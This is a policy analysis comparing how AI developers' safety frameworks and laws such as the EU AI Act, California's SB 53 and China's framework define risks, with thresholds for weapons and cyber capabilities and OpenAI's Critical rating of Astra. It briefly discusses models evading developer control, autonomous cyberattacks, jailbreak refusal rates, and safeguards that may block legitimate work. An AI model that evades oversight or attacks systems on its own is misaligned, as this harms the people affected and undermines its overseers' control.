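Many of the wider harms are already happening. Bengio and colleagues report well-documented cases of people using AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, although systematic data on how common or severe such cases are remains limited. A harm that looks negligible in a single conversation can also match a catastrophe in size when enough people are exposed to it. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. At a hypothetical rate of one grave injury per 100,000 users a year, these systems would gravely injure 7,000 people, enough to meet the casualty figure in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

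A developer may get no warning when its product harms people who don't use it, and it loses no customers. A job applicant whom an employer's AI tool unfairly rejects has no contract with the developer and may not know that a model was involved. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scam can't tell which model wrote the email. Defenders of a short list can argue that a developer would notice the first few dozen injuries and fix the product. That works fairly well if the victims are users who complain, but less well in cases like these. NVIDIA's process partly corrects this, because staff must describe who a product affects, and the company builds its list of hazards partly from public databases of AI incidents and consultation with stakeholders.

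One argument for covering more harms is that risks interact, so a company may misjudge even the catastrophic ones if it ignores the rest. To make this precise, Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions: the environment in which people use the model, the actors who might cause harm, the model's capabilities, and society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The same model can therefore be acceptable at one time and unacceptable at another. For example, if years of AI-generated disinformation had left people unwilling to believe health warnings, an epidemic would kill more of them, so a lower level of biological capability would be too dangerous to release. A developer that tested only for biological capability would not notice that the acceptable level had fallen.

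Small risks can also accumulate across releases, because each new model may add so little danger that its release looks acceptable. If many products depend on a few underlying models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them at once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists such interactions among the things that existing techniques capture poorly. This supports the claim that companies overlook them, but it also means nobody yet has a good method for including them. Tse and colleagues themselves recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each dimension, but outsiders would find such a judgment hard to check.

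### What a longer list would cost

The main worry is that a long list would draw attention away from catastrophic harms. NVIDIA's formula shows how this could happen even in a company with plenty of staff, because when frequent and catastrophic harms are scored on one scale, the frequent ones can rank higher. But a company doesn't have to treat every harm on its list as an equal reason to stop a release. The Shanghai framework roughly follows this approach, with four broad domains and a smaller set of red lines. OpenAI could similarly add social harms as Research Categories, though it would have to relax its criteria, and a category without a threshold might change very little.

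Measurement is a harder problem. NVIDIA names BBQ and BOLD as tests for biased language, but a model could do well on both and still help a bank treat applicants unfairly, because the result also depends on the bank's data and how its staff use the output. Simkin and colleagues admit that few public benchmarks directly target frontier risks and that a standard test may miss failures specific to one situation. Methods from other industries may help. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares company policies with international risk management standards and identifies ways each could strengthen the other. But other harms are also hard to measure. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, evidence on how well controls work is "severely limited" for frontier AI generally. Poor measurement is therefore a better reason to avoid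 setting a precise threshold for social harms than to leave them out of a policy.

Critics can also object that a longer list would duplicate product safety, consumer and anti-discrimination law. NVIDIA's category of at-scale discrimination includes both unlawful discrimination and bias more generally. The law forbids the unlawful kind whether or not a safety policy mentions it, and a court can order compensation, which a company's policy can't. However, courts usually act after someone has been harmed, and the defendant may be the employer or bank that used the model rather than the developer. The developer can test a model before release and, if it hosts the model itself, correct a flaw for every customer at once. The objection is therefore strongest where the law already requires developers themselves to look for these harms in advance.

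## What laws and official codes require developers to cover

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to look for harms to health, fundamental rights and society as well as for catastrophes. California's SB 53, the first US law of its kind, covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over a billion dollars' worth of property. China's official framework has the broadest list of risks, but it is voluntary guidance.

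### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. The strictest duties concern models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. A developer can contest this, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of companies with such models at 5 to 15 worldwide.

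Article 3 defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for example through the many products that other companies build on one model.

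This definition has no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to be sudden, so the slow loss of trust in news could qualify, even though it doesn't meet OpenAI's criteria for its Preparedness Framework. But the risk has to be specific to what the most capable models can do. This may exclude some everyday harms, such as convincing scam emails, which a small, cheap model can also write.

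Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
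- provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

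### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves open how a developer should assess a systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills that gap. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Ten of its twelve commitments are in the safety and security chapter, which is meant for developers of models with systemic risk.

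Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means. For companies that do sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code, which makes it easier for them to predict what the Commission will accept.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a signatory must always assess four "specified" risks. The Code defines them roughly as follows:

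- CBRN weapons: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with them, or makes an attack much worse. Accidents count too.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort what people believe or do, by targeting either large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

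Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. An appendix to the Code gives examples to consider, including major accidents, harm to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. The large US developers' voluntary policies don't cover most of these.

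Suppose a developer has a chatbot with a hundred million users, some of whom depend on it emotionally. Because public mental health is among the examples, the developer would have to consider whether this dependence is a systemic risk. It would look at how widely and how fast the harm spreads, whether people can reverse it, and what causes it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that causes can include a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities. If the developer found a systemic risk, it would have to treat it like the four specified ones. But it might instead decide that much weaker chatbots cause the same dependence, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer makes this judgement first, although the Commission can challenge it. The duty to look for social harms therefore doesn't guarantee that any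 particular one will appear in a company's framework.

For each risk it identifies, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and compares the result with the level of risk it has decided in advance to accept. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until the risk is acceptable. Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

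The developer records all this in a Framework, which resembles a safety policy, and a Model Report, which resembles a system card, and sends both to the AI Office. It publishes only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral AI, for example, has signed the Code but was one of the Seoul signatories that had not published a safety policy. If it has a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office a Framework, which the public may never see in full.

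The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", TechInformed reported, while Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it set Europe "down the wrong path". No Chinese company is on the list, and neither are NVIDIA, G42, Naver and Magic, which all have safety policies.

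Seven of the twelve companies with published policies have therefore agreed to cover the same four specified risks for any model they have with systemic risk, even though their own policies list different ones. xAI's partial refusal doesn't change this, because the chapters it rejected deal with transparency and copyright. Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk, and so do Chinese developers that offer such models in the EU.

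### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

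California's law requires only large frontier developers to publish a safety policy, which it calls a frontier AI framework. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a model above the law's computing limit would still have to publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A big company whose best model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would fall under the EU's rules but not California's. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to first check whether the law applies to them.

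The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
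- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

SB 53 treats cyberattacks more narrowly than the Code does, because it covers them only when the model acts without meaningful human supervision. The Code's definition of cyber offence has no such condition. If a criminal used a model to shut down the computers of several hospitals, directing it at each step, and 60 patients died, the attack would not seem to fit SB 53's definition, although a court might disagree about what counts as meaningful supervision. The attack would fit if the model had picked the hospitals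 and broken in on its own.

SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so 60 separate deaths that a chatbot contributed to over a year would not meet the threshold. Harm that builds up gradually across society would not meet it either. Manipulation is not on the law's list of risks, except where a model acting on its own commits theft by deceiving people. A California developer could therefore comply with SB 53 while ignoring nearly every social harm. But within the areas it covers, the law applies to much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where severe harm starts at thousands of casualties.

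A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten matters. These include:

- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards it applies;
- its review of the risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- its use of outside assessors;
- its protection of unreleased model weights;
- its handling of critical safety incidents;
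- the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 lets each developer set the thresholds and safeguards in its own framework, which it must then follow. For instance, the developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. For each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, which can be part of a system card. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

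Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a compliant one or makes a prohibited statement. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the highest EU fine would be $600 million, and California would need to prove 600 violations to match it. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity than about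 California's penalty.

California may change which developers its law covers. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows SB 53, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and requires large developers to publish a framework. It is stricter in some ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

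Illinois also has a bill, SB 315. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, lists SB 315 among those laws, along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If Congress copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk unchanged, federal law would have the same gaps on human-directed cyberattacks and social harms.

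Congress could also pre-empt (override) state laws such as SB 53 with something weaker. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. By June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had drafted a bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act. That month, Anthropic argued that Congress should not pre-empt state law unless it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. Even then, the company wanted pre-emption to cover only the functions Congress took over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks.

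Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it does not change what the law requires of developers. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development.

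### China's official framework

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* came out in September 2025. TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it with other bodies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It has official backing and is separate from the similarly named framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

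The Chinese framework divides risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself and include unreliable models, flawed training data and insecure systems. Application risks come from how people use it and include cyberattacks, false content and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society and ethics, such as lost jobs, discrimination, emotional dependence on human-like chatbots and, in the extreme case, AI that escapes human control. The framework lists several harms that a European developer would have to identify for itself and that SB 53 leaves out.

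Unlike California's SB 53, China's framework is not a law and carries no penalties, though it may influence later technical standards and regulations. China's binding AI rules include the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They require companies that serve the public to prevent illegal content and discrimination, and they require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. These measures deal mainly with content and everyday harms, whereas SB 53 deals only with catastrophes.

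The table below compares the texts by kind of risk. It leaves out the RAISE Act because its coverage is so close to SB 53's.

| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | China: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | CBRN; cyber offence | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | Weapons knowledge; cyberattacks; other illegal uses |
| Unintended behaviour | Loss of control; major accidents as a further risk to consider | Cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Unreliable models; loss of control |
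| Information security | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights | Theft of and tampering with models; data leaks; insecure systems |
| Social harms | Harmful manipulation; duty to consider others, such as harm to mental health, discrimination and damage to democracy | No category | False content; discrimination; lost jobs; emotional dependence |
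| Developers covered | Those with models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Those with models above 10^26 operations; framework required only if revenue exceeds $500 million | No binding scope |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None |
| Start | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | Published September 2025 |

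### How companies responded

Developers had chosen which risks their policies covered, but now they also had to cover risks listed by legislators and officials. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document for legal compliance and kept the voluntary policy, rather than widening it.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan. Anthropic wrote in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that it would use the new document to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what it thinks best practice should be, even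 where that differs from the law.

The two documents overlap on chemical and biological weapons and on sabotage by misaligned models. Beyond that, their scope differs:

- The compliance framework also covers cyber offence, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for any of these.
- The Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for automated research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic doesn't list this among the risks in its compliance framework.

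Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced the compliance framework in December 2025, but included it in a description dated July 2026. Anthropic most likely covers manipulation because of the Code of Practice, which it has signed, since SB 53 has no such category.

The documents also use "catastrophic" for harms of very different sizes. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic declines to adopt a legal definition and uses the word in what it calls its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers events at least as bad as COVID-19. If a model gave expert-level help with a chemical attack that killed 60 people, the attack would meet SB 53's definition but fall far below the policy's threshold.

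Anthropic keeps the documents apart so that its voluntary policy can concentrate on the dangers it considers most important, without expanding to meet every legal obligation. The separation also makes the voluntary policy easier to revise. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. But readers now need both documents, because anyone who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy would wrongly conclude that Anthropic has no written framework for cyberattacks.

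The separation also affects what California can enforce. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its frontier AI framework, and Anthropic uses the compliance framework for that purpose. Breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy would therefore probably not violate SB 53 in itself, though a misleading statement in it about catastrophic risk could. When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies can't quietly abandon their commitments. That protection does not clearly extend to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote two months later. Anthropic can change even the compliance framework, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons.

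OpenAI's counterpart, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, serves both as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It combines the two sets of definitions. Its entry on loss of control, for example, covers both the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, as in the Code, and the autonomous crimes listed in SB 53. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on a legal computing threshold, so OpenAI can apply it to models the laws don't cover.

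A company may add a category to satisfy a law but treat it less thoroughly than the others. OpenAI's governance framework covers all CBRN threats, but its two higher risk tiers describe only biological and chemical ones, and the company builds its safeguards mainly against those. OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Still, one firm rule applies to every category. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced that risk sufficiently.

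The EU's broader duty has had little visible effect so far. OpenAI describes a process for identifying systemic risks, but the four categories in its governance framework are the same four that the Code specifies, as are the risks Anthropic lists for its compliance framework. Anthropic says it also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but it presents that work separately from the framework. Neither company's published legal framework includes mental health, discrimination or any other social harm beyond manipulation, though either may have told the AI Office about further risks in unpublished documents.

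## Misuse: weapons, cyberattacks and everyday abuse

Nearly every developer's safety policy covers chemical and biological weapons, and most also cover cyberattacks. Companies agree much less about how capable a model must be in these areas before it needs stronger safeguards. They mostly deal with more common abuse, such as fraud and fake sexual images, through their rules for customers.

### Whose ability the model raises

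Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another for more advanced threats. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, CB-1, applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and use it. OpenAI's similar threshold, High, applies to a model that gives meaningful help to "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating known threats. Only Anthropic's test includes using the weapon, so a model that helped only with production would more clearly meet OpenAI's threshold.

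CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, concerns a team that has millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading universities, but lacks a specialist it would normally have to recruit from the few hundred in the world. A model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for that specialist from design through use. Until May 2026, the threshold referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of AI companies' terms. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new wording excludes models that the old wording might have covered, such as one that makes such a team twice as fast without substituting for the missing specialist.

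A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention when connected to the right tools. The second test doesn't require the threat to be new, so a model that could make a known, regulated agent by itself would be Critical at OpenAI but would be covered by Anthropic's threshold for known weapons.

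The other large developers each describe the attacker differently. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, refers to people with low to medium resources, which concerns money and equipment more than training. Amazon refers to people who aren't experts in the subject, and Microsoft to anyone who wants to build such a weapon. Meta's 2025 policy described attackers with low or moderate skill for known weapons of medium impact, and attackers with high skill for more harmful ones.

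| Developer | Version | Whose ability the model raises | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Known weapons: people with basic technical training. Novel weapons: a well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | Capability |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | High: novices. Critical: experts, or the model working alone | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | People with low to medium resources | Capability, judged by the expected harm it adds |
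| Meta | 1.1, 2025 | Low, moderate or high skill, depending on the weapon | Outcome |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Anyone seeking a weapon | Capability, rated from low to critical |
| Amazon | 2025 | Non-experts | Capability |
| xAI | August 2025 | No particular group | Test score |

Google DeepMind has since added an earlier stage, "tracked capability levels", in certain domains (Google DeepMind, 2025, post updated April 2026). According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant, but before the model reaches a critical level.

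Policies also differ on nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA include them, but Meta does not. Anthropic had a threshold for all CBRN weapons in version 2.1 of its policy, but now covers nuclear and radiological ones only in its compliance framework. OpenAI treats them only as a Research Category, but its staff still build safeguards against requests for help with such weapons and test how reliably models refuse. If the risk grew, OpenAI would strengthen these safeguards in consultation with the US government.

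Developers can test some parts of a risk category more than others, even when their policy covers the whole category. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm than chemical ones, and it uses the results as indicators of both biological and chemical risk. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could therefore look safer than it is.

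### What counts as uplift

To say that a model helps someone, a developer has to decide what to compare it with. OpenAI compares its models with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. For novel weapons, Anthropic's comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but it gives no year for known weapons. Amazon gives no date and considers how much a model adds to other publicly available research and tools.

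If developers update the baseline as new models come onto the market, they can measure what a particular release changes. When a rival has already published a model that gives the same help, withholding a second one may protect nobody. But small increases in the help models give can then accumulate across releases without any one model crossing the threshold.

A fixed baseline prevents this, but models exceed it more easily each year. A mediocre model in 2026 could be far more useful than the tools of 2021 and still add nothing to what an attacker can already download. OpenAI partly allows for this at a later stage, when its safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models in judging whether the safeguards are sufficient.

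A capability trigger lets a developer run tests before anyone has attempted an attack, but the developer has to decide how well the tests represent the real task. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores for its automated tests, and its advisers then weigh all the evidence, so a model that passes a score doesn't automatically reach High. Meta's outcome trigger is closer to the harm, but someone must judge how much the model would contribute to a plot that also depends on money, materials and luck. A trigger based on a test score leaves the least room for argument. In its August 2025 policy, xAI aimed to release models only if they answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, but this measures how well a model refuses rather than what it can do.

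### One result under three policies

A hypothetical trial shows how much these choices can make policies differ. A developer recruits science graduates with no specialist training and gives them harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a known biological weapon. Graduates with only the tools of 2021 complete 10% of the tasks. Those who can use everything now public, including rival chatbots, complete 28%, and those who also have the developer's new model complete 30%. In a separate test, the version of the model meant for release answers two out of 100 forbidden questions.

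OpenAI would compare 30% with 10%. Because the model triples novices' success rate, OpenAI would probably rate it High, and would then have to add strong security controls and safeguards against misuse before releasing it. OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, to find out what an attacker could extract, so the rating wouldn't change because the released version refuses most dangerous questions.

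Amazon would compare 30% with 28% and would probably decide that two percentage points is not a material uplift. The threshold would then create no new duty. Under xAI's test, only the two answers out of 100 would matter, and they are within the limit. If the model had answered eight, xAI would have had to improve its refusals before release, but the graduates' results would be the same, and so would the verdicts at OpenAI and Amazon.

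In practice the companies would look at more evidence than this, and Amazon might already find 28% alarming. But none of the three would be misreading its own policy, so an outsider learns little from hearing that a model is "below the threshold" unless the developer also says what comparison it used.

### What follows once a model crosses

For known weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI promise broadly similar safeguards. Anthropic's protections, which it calls ASL-3, include classifiers (separate systems that screen for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards. GovAI notes that Anthropic promises to keep these protections regardless of what its competitors do. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release, but chooses them through a case-by-case review. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects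 that OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The companies differ more on novel weapons. OpenAI says it will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Anthropic doesn't promise to stop at CB-2, but it will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them.

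Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry than it commits to meeting itself. It says any developer at this level should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers with capable staff would be unlikely to get reliable help from the model. Its own plan is to extend existing protections to more uses, but not necessarily to make them harder to defeat. That could be a serious weakness, because a team with millions of dollars can spend months looking for a way past a classifier that would stop an amateur.

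### Thresholds for cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, companies focus less on whether the attacker is a novice than on how much of the attack the model can do itself. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice.

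To reach Critical, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own, or to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. High and Critical can be hard to tell apart, because OpenAI says in a post on cyber resilience that a High model may also be able to develop working attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws. The levels differ mainly in how many systems the model can attack and how much help it needs.

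Under Amazon's 2025 framework, a model crosses the threshold if it would let a moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of cyberattacks, find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Under Microsoft's, it crosses if it would significantly help someone carry out highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, the model's help with high-impact attacks must add to expected harm on a severe scale. A model that coached a person through an attack could cross any of these three thresholds, even if it could not carry out an attack alone. Under OpenAI's policy, such a model would reach High only if it removed a bottleneck, and it could not reach Critical.

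Anthropic has no cyber threshold in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It gives no specific reason, but it reserves the policy for the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. A wave of attacks on hospitals would be terrible but fall far short of its bar for a catastrophe. Anthropic could also reasonably argue that defenders can recover from many cyberattacks, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen. Against these arguments, OpenAI's threat model for Critical includes attacks on military and industrial systems and on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

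A line is also hard to draw because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. A bank testing its own defences and a criminal trying to rob it both need a model that can find flaws. With biological weapons, a company can block a fairly narrow range of requests and inconvenience relatively few scientists. In cybersecurity, if a company withheld a model from everyone because it crossed a threshold, defenders would also be left with weaker tools. OpenAI has responded by giving different users different levels of access.

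NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver set no thresholds, so a statement such as "our model is not at Critical" has no equivalent in their policies.

### Astra reaches Critical

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, which it released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model it had designated Critical in cybersecurity. It had released the first model it treated as High seven months earlier.

OpenAI based the decision on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only in the summer of 2026, all in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack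 a browser and an operating system, both well protected. It took over the computer running the browser and gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

This is strong evidence that Astra was dangerous, but it doesn't match the threshold exactly. OpenAI's definition refers to flaws of all severity levels in "many" critical systems, whereas the detailed examples in the announcement involve browsers and one operating system. ExploitBench starts from known flaws, so it provides little evidence about unknown ones. OpenAI had to judge that a model with these results could do the same elsewhere. It was probably right, since waiting for successful attacks on power grids and hospitals would have defeated the purpose of the threshold. But another company with the same results could have read "many" strictly and kept its model at High.

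OpenAI had already begun to act in August, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, besides pausing some internal work, it would ask government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model. This fits the Preparedness Framework, which requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical.

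It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. It cited both the break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra. But OpenAI reported that some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, and it continued smaller-scale training and testing while the largest run was on hold.

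OpenAI could reply that the halt only has to last until it has specified the safeguards, and that it specified them in August when it set out stricter rules on isolation, network access and monitoring. But it set out those rules in blog posts, although it had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework itself before any model reached Critical. When Astra reached Critical, version 2 was still in force and contained no Critical standard. Axios reported that most of the document dated back to 2023. Outsiders can see which controls OpenAI introduced, but they can't compare them with a standard set before it had a model to release.

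The framework also requires safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions), it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time, though real attempts aren't independent. OpenAI also screens requests with classifiers, looks for abuse spread over several conversations, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

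OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The wider public got a more restricted version. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even if the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Such mistakes could also hinder the defenders whom OpenAI wants to help. Some of the same safeguards also protect against a model attacking a system without being asked, which is unintended behaviour.

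### Whether the thresholds track real danger

A threshold is only useful if models that cross it are more dangerous. For biological weapons, the best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks that together resembled a piece of virus research. Some participants could use language models and the internet, and the others only the internet. This comparison is fairly close to OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021.

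About 5% of people with a language model finished the whole series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People with a model did slightly better on four of the five tasks, but these differences weren't significant either. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that using a model made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with an uncertainty range from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely.

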